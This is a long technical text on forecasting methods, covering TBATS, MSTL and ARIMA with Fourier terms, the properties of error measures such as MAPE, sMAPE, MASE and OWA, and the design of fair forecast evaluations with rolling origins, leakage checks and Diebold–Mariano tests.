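The Box-Cox transformation requires positive data. According to the change log of forecast, `tbats` has accepted zeros and negative values since 2013. The code then switches the transformation off, which leaves only additive seasonality, as in `ets`. With missing values, `tbats` uses only the longest unbroken stretch of data.

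With the transformation, the point forecasts from `tbats` are by default medians of the forecast distribution, not means. If ω = 0 and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the mean is 4.6 per cent above the median. A planner who adds up thousands of such forecasts will underestimate total demand unless the bias adjustment is on.

TBATS can misrepresent a seasonal shape because the code caps the number of harmonics for a seasonal period m at (m − 1) / 2, rounded down. Quarterly data get a single harmonic, which cannot represent a difference between odd and even quarters. In the example series, the seasonal terms are −16.3, 4.4, 24.1 and −12.2, and the closest single wave is −20.2, 8.3, 20.2 and −8.3. Replacing the terms with this wave in the forecast with additive trend and season raises the mean absolute error for year 4 from 0.60 to 4.4, though the ARMA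 errors in TBATS may recover the missing part. ETS is safer for quarterly series.

The cap on harmonics is stricter when one period is a multiple of another. The seventh harmonic of a 168-hour week is the same wave as the first harmonic of a 24-hour day. To avoid duplication, the code allows only six weekly harmonics, and only four for the bank calls. All of these waves take longer than a day to complete a cycle, so they can lower the whole of Saturday but cannot give it a later morning peak than Friday. Electricity demand and call volumes often differ between days in this way.

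TBATS cannot use outside variables such as holidays or prices. Research tips' *Exponential smoothing and regressors* argues against including them in exponential smoothing because the resulting models are never "forecastable", a technical condition that requires, roughly, the influence of the starting values to die away. Hyndsight's *TBATS with regressors* warns that `tbats` ignores outside variables without an error message, so a user may believe that the model includes them.

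Harmonics are a poor substitute for a holiday variable. To produce a four-day dip in a 354-day year, a model needs harmonics up to the 44th, which has a half-cycle of about four days. With fewer, the dip spreads over the surrounding weeks.

TBATS is also slow. *11.1 Complex seasonality*, from an earlier edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, cuts the bank series to its last 1,001 observations before fitting. That is less than six working days, so the weekly cycle barely begins to repeat. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos also caution that the automated procedure "does not always work". In his course slides *Forecasting in R*, Hyndman notes that the prediction intervals are often too wide.

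### Decomposition followed by a simple forecast

A decomposition-based method splits the series into seasonal patterns and a remaining part, forecasts each separately and adds the results. The usual decomposition is STL (seasonal-trend decomposition using loess). Loess smooths a series by fitting a small weighted regression around each point. STL smooths the values for each season across successive cycles, so a pattern can change gradually, and a window setting controls how fast it can change.

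STL handles one seasonal period. Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2021), in *MSTL*, extended it to several:

1. Drop any period that is at least half the length of the series, and sort the rest from shortest to longest.
2. Fill in missing values and, if the user asks, apply a Box-Cox transformation.
3. Extract the pattern for the shortest period with STL and subtract it. Do the same for the next period.
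4. Repeat the cycle, each time adding one pattern back and estimating it again from data without the others.
5. Take the trend from the last STL fit. What is left is the remainder.

The order matters because a weekly pattern can absorb the daily one if the weekly pattern is extracted first. After the decomposition, forecasters commonly use the seasonal naive method for each seasonal pattern and ETS or ARIMA for the seasonally adjusted series. OTexts' *12.1 Complex seasonality* does this for the bank calls, with a square root transformation to keep the forecasts positive. The `stlm` function in the FFORMA pool has used MSTL since 2018.

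Bandara and colleagues compared how well MSTL and TBATS recover known patterns. They made 100 variants of an hourly electricity series from Victoria, Australia, by reshuffling blocks of the remainder. The table shows root mean squared errors.

| | MSTL | TBATS |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the trend | 207.6 | 742.1 |
| Error in the daily pattern | 149.2 | 348.9 |
| Error in the weekly pattern | 180.5 | 383.1 |
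| Total time for 100 series | 7 seconds | 2,521 seconds |

The accuracy comparison is biased towards MSTL, because the researchers took the "true" patterns from an MSTL decomposition of the original series. Their simulations are more balanced. TBATS recovered the daily and weekly patterns more accurately in all six settings on hourly data, while MSTL recovered the trend and the yearly pattern more accurately in all six on daily data. However, the simulated patterns were sums of sine and cosine waves, which suits TBATS. None of these tests measures forecast accuracy, and a decomposition can use later data to estimate earlier patterns, whereas TBATS uses only past data.

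The difference in speed is much clearer. At 25 seconds a series, TBATS would take about 70 hours for 10,000 series of this length on the same laptop-class processor, while MSTL would take about 12 minutes. MSTL's forecasting step adds some time, but it uses non-seasonal ETS, which is fast.

### ARIMA with Fourier terms

The other alternative to TBATS also uses sine and cosine waves, but as regression variables (called Fourier terms) with fixed coefficients. An ARIMA model then describes the regression errors. This method can handle any seasonal period, whole or fractional, and several periods at once. It assumes that the seasonal pattern never changes. According to OTexts, this is a small disadvantage except in long series, because seasonality is usually very stable.

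Hyndsight's *Forecasting weekly data* fitted an ARIMA model and a TBATS model to the petrol series from February 1991 to May 2005. The ARIMA model used 12 pairs of Fourier terms and had 31 parameters. TBATS used 8 pairs and had 26 parameters, with an ω of 0.999, so the transformation had almost no effect. The two models' forecasts for the next two years were almost identical. According to the post, TBATS is preferable when the seasonality changes over time or has several periods, and ARIMA is preferable when useful outside variables are available.

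The selected number of Fourier pairs is not very stable. The Hyndsight search stopped as soon as the AICc no longer fell. *12.1 Weekly, daily and sub-daily data*, a later textbook treatment of the same series, considered up to 25 pairs and chose 18, probably because it searched past the first minimum. For the bank calls, OTexts found that AICc tends to select too many pairs when periods are long, and set 10 daily and 5 weekly pairs by judgement. The method needs a rule in place of that judgement before it can run unattended on thousands of series.

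ARIMA with Fourier terms can include holidays as variables that equal 1 on the holiday and 0 otherwise, which is the best way to handle Easter, Eid or the Chinese New Year. Periods of varying length, such as the 28 to 31 days between month-end paydays, are harder for every method here. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), on the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database, notes that neither STL nor Fourier terms can represent them exactly, so the estimated effects are too small or fall on the wrong dates. It also notes that day-of-week effects can be larger in summer than in winter. TBATS adds its weekly and yearly patterns together, so it can represent this only if demand is also higher in summer and the Box-Cox transformation captures how the weekly effect grows with demand.

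## Error measures that can be averaged across series

Comparing the methods in a pool requires one score per method, so errors must be averaged across thousands of series. When the series differ in size, the largest ones can dominate an average of raw errors. Suppose one product sells about 10,000 units a month and another about 10. Method A misses by 500 units on the first and 8 on the second, while method B misses by 550 and 2. Method A has the lower average error, 254 against 276, even though its error on the small product is about 80% of sales.

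Five of the 1,001 series in the M-Competition, a 1982 comparison of forecasting methods, dominated the rankings by squared error, according to a re-examination by Chatfield cited in Armstrong and Collopy's *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (1992). Raw errors also depend on units, so converting one series from dollars to yen multiplies its errors by the exchange rate. Hewamalage and colleagues accept raw errors where the size of a series reflects its importance, as when a retailer measures every product's sales in the same currency and cares about the total.

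### Definitions

Every measure below uses the forecast error e = y − F, where y is the actual value and F is the forecast. Averages are over all the forecasts being scored, except where the definition refers to the training data.

- MAE (mean absolute error): the average of |e|
- RMSE (root mean squared error): the square root of the average of e²
- MAPE (mean absolute percentage error): the average of 100 × |e| / |y|
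- sMAPE (symmetric MAPE): the average of 200 × |e| / (|y| + |F|)
- MASE (mean absolute scaled error): MAE divided by the average of |y(t) − y(t−m)| in the training data
- RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error): RMSE divided by the square root of the average of (y(t) − y(t−m))² in the training data
- OWA (overall weighted average): the average of two ratios, a method's sMAPE divided by that of Naive2 and its MASE divided by that of Naive2

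When m is the seasonal period, MASE and RMSSE divide by the in-sample error of the seasonal naive forecast. Many researchers set m = 1 even for seasonal data, which makes the divisor the in-sample error of the one-step naive forecast. In the example series, the average absolute change is 9.125 units between the same quarter of consecutive years and 20.6 units between consecutive quarters. The table shows the scores of three forecasts of year 4.

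| | Naive | Seasonal naive | Seasonal naive with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 19.25 | 9.50 | 0.56 |
| RMSE | 25.3 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| MAPE | 12.1% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| sMAPE | 13.5% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| MASE, seasonal scale | 2.11 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| MASE, one-step scale | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| RMSSE, seasonal scale | 2.75 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| RMSSE, one-step scale | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

All the measures give the same ranking here because the gaps between the methods are so large. The naive forecast's RMSE is well above its MAE because one miss of 45 units, at the third-quarter peak, makes up 79 per cent of its squared error.

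### Percentage errors

MAPE has no units and is easy to explain to a manager, but it needs data with a meaningful zero. A forecast that misses a temperature of 10 degrees Celsius by 2 degrees has an error of 20 per cent, while the same miss in Fahrenheit is 3.6 degrees out of 50, or 7.2 per cent. MAPE is also undefined whenever an actual value is zero, and can be very large when one is close to zero. If a shop sells one unit and the forecast was five, the error is 400 per cent, which adds as much to the average as forty errors of 10 per cent.

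Sales cannot be negative, so a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100 per cent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Low forecasts therefore tend to get better scores. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, repeat an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which demand is equally likely to take any value from 10 to 50. A forecast of 30 has the lowest MAE, 10 units, and an expected MAPE of 44 per cent. A forecast of 22 has a higher MAE, 11.6 units, but a lower MAPE, 38 per cent. A planner who chose methods by MAPE would therefore have persistent shortages. According to *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, forecasters judged by measures of this kind may have an incentive to report forecasts that are too low or too high, depending on the measure.

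Percentage errors also give less weight to misses at seasonal peaks. In the example, seasonal naive misses the third-quarter peak by 11 units and the first quarter by 9, but the percentage errors are 6.4 and 7.2. For an electricity supplier, the peak may be the only value that matters. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) avoids this distortion by dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual values. For seasonal naive, WAPE is 6.5 per cent. It can be computed when some actual values are zero, but a series with a strong trend has no stable mean to scale the errors by.

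Makridakis proposed sMAPE in 1993 to remedy the asymmetry of MAPE, and the M3 and M4 competitions used it. Svetunkov (2026), in *sMAPE*, explains why it does not work as intended. If actual sales are 100 units, a forecast of 150 has an sMAPE of 40 per cent, and a forecast of 50 has one of 67 per cent. A higher forecast enlarges the denominator, so the measure now favours forecasts that are slightly too high. It is symmetric only in ratios, so forecasts of 1,000 and 10, ten times too high and ten times too low, both score 163.6 per cent.

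sMAPE also has a ceiling of 200 per cent, which makes very bad forecasts look alike. With actual sales of 1,000, forecasts of 50,000 and 200,000 score 192 and 198 per cent. Every non-zero forecast scores exactly 200 per cent if the actual value is zero, as does any forecast whose sign is opposite to that of the actual value, so sMAPE is useless on differenced data. The M3 version left out the absolute values in the denominator and could be negative. For example, an actual value of −3 and a forecast of 1 would give −400 per cent.

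Svetunkov reports that the M4 organisers knew about these problems and kept sMAPE because it is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier competitions. Those are reasonable grounds for reporting sMAPE alongside another measure, but not for using it to select methods.

### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE after trying the existing measures on three ordinary series: one from the M3 competition, monthly stock returns for Disney, and monthly sales of a lubricant. Of the measures they tabulated, only MASE gave finite values for all three. The others were infinite or undefined in some cases because the series contained zeros, negative values or repeated values. MASE is undefined only if all the training values are the same, which happens in large collections, for example with a product that had no sales before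 the forecast origin. The forecaster has to leave such series out or set a minimum for the divisor, and should state which.

MASE treats errors of the same size equally, whether they are positive or negative and whether they fall at a peak or a trough. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE fits the standard statistical tests of equal accuracy, while various other measures do not. The main practical drawback of MASE is that it is hard to explain to anyone outside forecasting.

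A MASE below 1 does not necessarily mean that a method beats the naive forecast, though it is often read that way. MASE divides errors on later data by a scale computed from the training data, so the naive forecast's own MASE is usually not 1. In the example it is 0.93 on the one-step scale, so a method that scores between 0.93 and 1 does worse than the naive forecast. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) makes the same point about seasonal naive on the monthly M4 series. Comparing a method with the naive forecast requires scoring both on the same test data.

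MASE also depends on the horizon, so values for different horizons are not comparable. On a random walk, the naive forecast is the best possible one, and its expected error grows with the square root of the horizon while the one-step scale stays the same. Its expected MASE is therefore about 1.8 over six steps, 2.4 over twelve and 2.9 over eighteen. Hyndman and Koehler's solution is to scale by in-sample errors at the same horizon, but Hewamalage and colleagues consider this complicated to implement and harder to interpret.

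### How the scale sets the weights

Every method's error on a series is divided by the same number, so the choice of scale doesn't affect which method has the lowest error on that series. It can change which method has the lowest average error across series, because each series gets a weight of one over its scale. The example series has a weight of 1 / 9.125 with the seasonal scale and 1 / 20.6 with the one-step scale, so an error of the same size adds less than half as much to the average with the one-step scale.

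Series without seasonality change in the opposite direction. Take a quarterly random walk whose average absolute change is 10 units per quarter. Over four quarters the average change is about 20, so the seasonal scale halves its weight. An error of one unit on the example series counts 2.2 times as much as one on the random walk if both have seasonal scales, and about half as much if both have one-step scales. This can reverse a comparison:

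| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE on the example series | 5 | 8 |
| MAE on the random walk | 20 | 17 |
| Average MASE, seasonal scale | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Average MASE, one-step scale | 1.12 | 1.04 |

The M4 competition used the seasonal scale for its monthly, quarterly and hourly series. Hyndman and Koehler used the one-step scale when they applied MASE to the M3 data, and M5 used it for RMSSE. Published MASE values are comparable only if the scale, the horizon and the set of series are the same.

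A scale is also an estimate, and a poor one on a short series. With 24 monthly observations, it is an average of only 12 seasonal differences. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?*, the standard deviation of the scale for one type of series was 33 per cent of its mean across random samples of 24 observations, and 9 per cent across samples of 200. For another type, the figure was 34 to 44 per cent at every length. This variation makes the average MASE imprecise, but it affects ratios between two methods on the same series much less.

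Because RMSSE squares the changes in the training data, it is more sensitive than MASE to old outliers. Suppose a series of 101 observations changes by 5 units at every step. A single recording error of about 100 units creates two changes of about 100, which raises the MASE scale from 5 to 6.9 and the RMSSE scale from 5 to about 15. Every method's RMSSE on that series falls to about a third, so the series has about a third of its former weight in the average.

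### OWA

M4 ranked point forecasts by OWA, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Under the competition's rule, which Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) quote, the organisers first average sMAPE and MASE over all series and only then divide by the averages for Naive2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Suppose a method has an average sMAPE of 8.50 and an average MASE of 0.939, and Naive2 has 9.22 and 1.092. The ratios are 0.922 and 0.860, and

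OWA = (0.922 + 0.860) / 2 = 0.891

The method's errors are about 11 per cent lower than Naive2's. Averaging the errors across series before dividing by Naive2's average prevents a series that Naive2 forecasts almost perfectly from producing a huge ratio.

OWA combines two measures that can rank methods differently, and half of it has the faults of sMAPE. It also depends on how well Naive2 does. In the example series, Naive2's seasonality test misses the seasonal pattern, and seasonal naive has an OWA of 0.50. If the test had detected the pattern, the same forecast would have an OWA of 1.66. These effects partly average out over 100,000 series, but an OWA calculated on a few hundred short series is much less reliable.

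### The mean or the median

The error measure also determines which kind of point forecast scores best. Raising a forecast by one unit reduces the absolute error by one for every actual value above the forecast and increases it by one for every value below. The MAE is therefore lowest at the median, where half the values are on each side. Squared errors give more weight to distant values and are lowest on average at the mean. The median and mean are the same for a symmetric distribution, but for skewed data no single forecast can be best on both measures.

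Intermittent demand is the extreme case. A spare part with monthly demands of 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 6 has a median demand of 0 and a mean of 1.5.

| Forecast for every month | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 2.77 | 60% |
| The mean, 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 172% |

The sMAPE column counts a forecast of zero for a month with zero demand as an error of zero, since the formula gives 0 / 0. The forecast of zero scores clearly better on MAE and sMAPE, but a firm that followed it would never stock the part. It also scores better on MASE, which divides both MAEs by the same number. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) cites Kolassa's argument that MAE, MASE and MAPE are all unsuitable for such data. This is a reason to use RMSSE, as M5 did for its many intermittent series. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) also uses RMSSE for two sets of retail sales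 data, and uses MASE for the monthly M3 and M4 series.

Less extreme skewness has a smaller effect, which is easier to overlook. After a Box-Cox transformation, `tbats` forecasts the median by default, which gives it an advantage on MASE and a disadvantage on RMSSE compared with methods that forecast the mean. Similarly, a neural network trained to minimise absolute errors has an advantage on MAE over networks trained to minimise squared errors. Forecasts that will be added up should still be means. For a thousand parts like the one above, the medians add up to zero and the means to 1,500 units a month.

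Researchers disagree on whether to score one forecast with several measures. Kolassa argues against it because the best point forecast depends on the measure. Hewamalage and colleagues regard using several as a sanity check, which works when errors are roughly symmetric. On skewed data, a forecaster should first decide whether to forecast the mean or the median, then use the measure that matches.

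### Averaging ratios

Scaling removes the units from errors, but their average can still be misleading. Davydenko and Fildes consider a method whose MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and twice the benchmark's on another. The gain and the loss cancel out, but the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the benchmark appears 25 per cent better. Swapping the two methods gives the same mean, so each method appears worse than the other.

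Davydenko and Fildes recommend the average relative MAE, a weighted geometric mean of error ratios. For each series, they divide the method's out-of-sample MAE by the benchmark's on the same periods. They average the logarithms of these ratios, weighting each series by its number of forecasts, and exponentiate the result. They use a geometric mean because it treats gains and losses symmetrically, so equally weighted ratios of 2 and 1/2 average to 1. Average MASE is an arithmetic mean of ratios, so it tends to make the benchmark look better than it is. Extreme values can also distort it when the scale of a short series happens to be small.

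In a test on 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products from a consumer goods manufacturer, whether experts' adjustments improved the software's forecasts depended on the error measure.

| | Software forecast | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MAE divided by mean sales, averaged | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

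Upward adjustments raised MAPE from 38.9 to 61.5 per cent and left MASE at 0.97, but improved accuracy by 4 per cent as measured by the average relative MAE. MAPE is worse after the adjustments because a few months with low sales have very large percentage errors. Trimming the most extreme 2 per cent of errors narrows the gap but does not reverse it. The average relative MAE probably gives the most reliable result of the three, since it treats large and small ratios equally, but it measures the typical proportional change in error, not the change in cost.

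With a geometric mean, near-perfect forecasts on one series can outweigh bad forecasts on many others. If a method's error is 50 per cent above the benchmark's on nine series and a thousandth of the benchmark's on the tenth, the geometric mean of the error ratios is 0.72. An error of zero on one series makes the mean zero, whatever the other errors are. Davydenko and Fildes suggest trimming the highest and lowest 5 per cent of the log ratios. They also want more than five forecasts per series, because with a single forecast the ratios are unstable and can favour a method with occasional very large errors.

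Ranks do not depend on the scale of the series. The forecaster ranks the methods on each series and averages the ranks, or counts how often a method beats the benchmark. Neither measure shows how large the differences are. A method that is 1 per cent better than the benchmark on nine series but has three times its error on the tenth wins 90 per cent of the time, although the geometric mean of its relative errors is 1.11. Ranks also depend on which other methods take part. The system in *TW3Cast* (Rochet, 2026) came third of 130 entries on the public GIFT-Eval leaderboard for forecasting systems in September 2026, with a mean MASE rank of 19.4 over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. A system can therefore place third overall and still rank far from first on many of the combinations.

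The mix of series affects any of these averages. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) note that yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95 per cent of M4, so they dominate its overall scores. A method that excels on hourly data barely improves its overall score. For a firm using published results, the average for its own data frequency is more useful than the overall one.

### Scoring intervals and distributions

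Point forecast measures ignore uncertainty, but stock levels depend on it. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs a shop 9 euros and each unsold unit costs 1. The cheapest order is the 0.9 quantile of demand, the value that demand stays below nine times in ten. Pinball loss scores a forecast q of the quantile τ:

- τ × (y − q) if the actual value y is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

With τ = 0.9 and a forecast of q = 150, an actual value of 172 gives a pinball loss of 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, and an actual value of 128 gives 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. At τ = 0.5, pinball loss is half the absolute error. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantile they believe in. *Foundation or Formula?* averages it over the nine deciles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and divides by the MASE scale so that the results can be averaged across series. The deciles do not test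 the tails, so a planner who needs the 0.99 quantile has to score it separately.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. If P(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (P(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 for values of x from the actual value upwards and 0 below it. The score equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. For a forecast with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error, so a forecaster can compare point and distribution forecasts on one scale. In the example series, seasonal naive forecasts 161 for the third quarter of year 4, and the actual value is 172. As a point forecast its score is 11. With its standard deviation of 9.2 and a normal distribution, the CRPS is 6.9, because the forecast admits that it may be wrong.

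Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the prediction intervals, and for 95 per cent intervals it should be close to 0.95. Coverage alone is not enough, because very wide intervals can cover every value. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a 95 per cent interval from L to U, it is U − L plus 40 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside. For other levels, the factor is 2 / α, where α is the share of values that should fall outside. Dividing by the seasonal naive scale and averaging gives the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), which M4 used to rank prediction intervals. Its organisers also reported the absolute difference between each method's coverage and 0.95.

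The table shows these measures for the 95 per cent intervals for year 4. The last row is for the model that the rules of `auto.arima` select, a seasonal random walk with drift.

| | Values covered | Average width | MSIS | CRPS, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4 of 4 | 138 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 of 4 | 36 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

All three methods have the same coverage, but their interval scores differ by a factor of about 30. Intervals that are too narrow can score worse than the naive ones. For the third quarter, an interval from 156 to 166 misses the actual value by 6 units and scores 10 + 40 × 6 = 250, against 156 for the naive interval. Because a single miss adds a large penalty, MSIS is volatile on small collections of series.

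Averaged coverage can also hide errors that cancel out. If a method's 95 per cent intervals cover every value on half of the series and only 90 per cent on the other half, its overall coverage is 95 per cent, although the intervals are too wide on the first half and too narrow on the second. Reporting coverage separately by horizon and by type of series exposes more of these errors, especially for methods such as `thetaf` whose intervals are too narrow at long horizons.

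## Test design and significance tests

An average error describes only the forecasts it includes. The ranking of two methods can change when the forecaster starts from a different quarter or refits the models less often, so the design of a test can matter as much as the error measure.

### A test step by step

A fair test of a pool copies what the organisation will do when it forecasts for real:

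1. Split each series in time. The most recent part is the test period, the part just before it is for tuning, and everything earlier is for fitting.
2. Choose one or more forecast origins, starting at the end of the tuning period.
3. At each origin, refit every method to the data up to that date, or keep the old parameters and only add the new observations.
4. Forecast every step up to the longest horizon the organisation needs.
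5. Score all the methods on the same series, origins and steps.
6. Average the errors within each series, then across series.

A rolling-origin evaluation, also known as time series cross-validation, tests forecasts from several successive origins. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), for example, uses this design with data on 38 houses. The test period lasts 359 days, and the 180 days before it serve only for tuning. Each method forecasts 30 days from each of 48 origins, spaced seven days apart, for a total of 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per method. Before scoring, the code checks that all the methods cover the same houses, origins and steps. Without this check, a method that failed on the hardest series could get a better average than methods that forecast them all.

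The design has two weaknesses. All the origins fall on Sundays, so the one-day-ahead scores cover only Mondays. A step of eight days would have spread the origins over the week. Successive 30-day forecasts also overlap by 23 days, so the 48 origins contain much less information than 48 separate months would.

A test period of n observations allows n − h + 1 forecast origins at horizon h, so a longer horizon allows fewer origins. M4 used the last 18 months of each monthly series to test a single 18-step forecast. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) uses the same 18 months with a six-month horizon, which gives 13 origins but does not test forecasts more than six months ahead.

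### One origin or several

Three benchmarks forecast the example series from each quarter of year 3, and the table gives their mean absolute error over the next four quarters.

| Origin | Naive | Drift | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 of year 3 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| Q2 of year 3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| Q3 of year 3 | 23.5 | 33.3 | 9.5 |
| Q4 of year 3 | 19.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Average | 19.8 | 20.9 | 9.5 |

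The drift forecast's error is 23 per cent lower than the naive forecast's from the last origin alone, but 6 per cent higher over all four origins. It does worse overall because it extends a slope that is much too steep when the data end at the seasonal peak. A test from a single origin can therefore favour a method that suits one phase of the year.

Testing on many series can partly make up for using a single forecast origin. Competitions use one origin so that the organisers can keep the test data secret. Hewamalage and colleagues consider a single origin sufficient for collections such as M3 and M4, in which the series end on different dates. It provides much weaker evidence when all the series end on the same day. Suppose a retailer compares two methods on 1,000 products from one origin, just before a heatwave. If the differences between the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.1 between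 products, the average over all 1,000 is only as precise as an average over about ten independent products. The test shows which method did better in the heatwave, but it is little evidence of which would do better in an ordinary month.

Rolling origins over fewer series show how accuracy varies over the year and at each horizon, but 48 origins for 38 houses in one city provide no evidence about houses elsewhere. Tashman (2000) recommends rolling origins, refitted coefficients and several test periods for individual series. For competitions, he recommends precisely described groups of series that are similar within each group and different between groups. A firm with thousands of series can combine broad coverage with rolling origins by testing a random sample of them from origins that span at least one full seasonal cycle.

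### Refitting the models

Tashman distinguishes recalibrating a model, which means re-estimating its parameters, from updating it, which means giving it the new observations but keeping the old parameters. Forecasters usually recalibrate ETS and ARIMA at every origin, but they often retrain machine learning models only occasionally because training is slow.

Refitting everything can be slow for a classical pool too. TBATS needed 25 seconds per series on hourly data, and at that rate 10,000 series and 12 origins would take 35 days on one laptop-class processor. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, tested schedules from full refitting to none on large sets of monthly and daily series. Re-estimating some parameters without choosing the model form again gave similar or better accuracy with much less computation. The test should use the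 same refitting schedule that the organisation will use.

The forecaster also has to decide how much history to keep. An expanding window adds each new observation to the fitting data, while a rolling window also drops the oldest one to keep the length constant. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the choice makes little difference to ETS, which gives the distant past almost no weight, and an expanding window suits short series.

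The refitting schedule can change which method wins. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, forecast daily levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 425 European stations. They compared a naive forecast, a seasonal ARIMA model and XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. In one design they fitted the models once, on data that ended 637 days before the test period at the median station. In the other they refitted them every month. Both designs scored the same forecasts, one to seven days ahead. The model that won at most horizons differed between the designs at 35.3 per cent of the stations, and at 31.5 per cent of 365 US monitors in another test. Monahan and da Silva concluded that the age of the training data was not the main reason for the difference.

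Smaller choices mattered less. Moving the monthly refits by 15 days changed the winner at 4.9 per cent of the European stations. On a scale from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal, the whole ranking moved by an average of 0.80 between the two designs and 0.23 with the 15-day shift. In an earlier version, the shift also changed which dates were scored, and the average was 0.72. Comparing results from different test dates can therefore disturb a ranking almost as much as changing the design.

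### Leakage

Leakage means that a model uses information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. It often happens when the forecaster smooths, decomposes or normalises the whole series before splitting it. For quarterly data, the usual centred moving average covers two quarters on either side. Its value at the fourth quarter of year 3 therefore includes the first two quarters of year 4, half of the example's test period.

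Some leaks occur when a test uses data before they would have been available. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead using a summary of the whole current day. It cannot run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five see the forecast only after the day it covers has begun. Agencies also revise economic statistics. If an agency first reports growth of 0.2 per cent and later corrects it to 0.5, a naive forecast of 0.5 uses a figure that was not yet available at the origin. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) therefore recommends reconstructing the data as they stood at each origin.

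When series end on different dates, one series can contain information about another's future. This cannot affect ETS or ARIMA, which use one series at a time. But a model trained across series could use what it learned about the 2020 pandemic from one series to forecast another that ends in 2019. A pretrained model may even have been trained on the test data.

Tuning on the test period is also leakage. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally accurate variants of a method, and their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of the 20 will look about 3.7 per cent better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing among the variants on the tuning period and fixing every setting before they run the test.

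### Fair baselines

A baseline is fair if it gets the same history and forecast origins as the competing method, the correct seasonal period, and a sound implementation. The ARIMA baseline in the Informer paper had no seasonal terms, so it did not meet the seasonal period requirement. Shortening the history can be just as harmful. In the example series, `ets` would probably drop the trend with three years of data and keep it with four.

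Software defaults can also turn a strong baseline into a weak one. According to its help page, *AutoETS* in sktime, another Python library, defaults to a seasonal period of 1, with no trend, no seasonality and no automatic selection. A researcher who keeps these defaults gets simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line for the example series. Turning on automatic selection is not enough, because the seasonal period is still 1.

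A published comparison should state the package, the version and every setting that differs from the default, because the year alone does not identify the software. CRAN's *Package ‘forecast’* (2026) covers version 9.0.1 from February, but version 9.0.2 followed in March. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) adds that researchers should give the statistical methods the same advantages, such as averaging and proper cross-validation, that they had in the studies that established them as strong benchmarks.

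### Two methods on one series

Even in a fair test, one method may have a lower error than another by luck. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the methods are equally accurate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

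The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts of one series. For each date it calculates d(t), the loss from the first forecast minus the loss from the second, where the loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or another measure. With T dates, the statistic is

DM = √T × (mean of d) / σ

A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The variance σ² accounts for autocorrelation in the differences d and equals γ(0) + 2 × (γ(1) + γ(2) + …), where γ(j) is the covariance between values of d that are j dates apart. If the mean difference over 48 forecasts is 2 units and the standard deviation is 8, the statistic is 1.73 without autocorrelation. If the correlation between neighbouring differences is 0.5 and halves with each further step, σ² triples and the statistic falls to 1.0.

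Errors in forecasts several steps ahead are nearly always correlated because the forecasts overlap. The test allows for this if the correlation fades quickly and the mean and variance of d stay constant. Hewamalage and colleagues also list normality as an assumption, but Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, note that the test is valid for non-normal errors in large samples.

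Coroneo and Iacone show that strong autocorrelation in the loss differential, d, makes it harder to detect a real difference in accuracy. Beyond a certain point, the test often gives a significant result when there is no difference. Naive benchmarks are a common cause of this autocorrelation. If the benchmark for inflation is a constant 2 per cent and inflation stays far from 2 for a year, the benchmark's errors are large every month, so d is strongly autocorrelated. In euro area data, the test did not show that an autoregressive model beat this benchmark at short horizons, although the model was more accurate. It can be easier to show an advantage over a good rival than over a poor one. They suggest running a unit-root test on d first.

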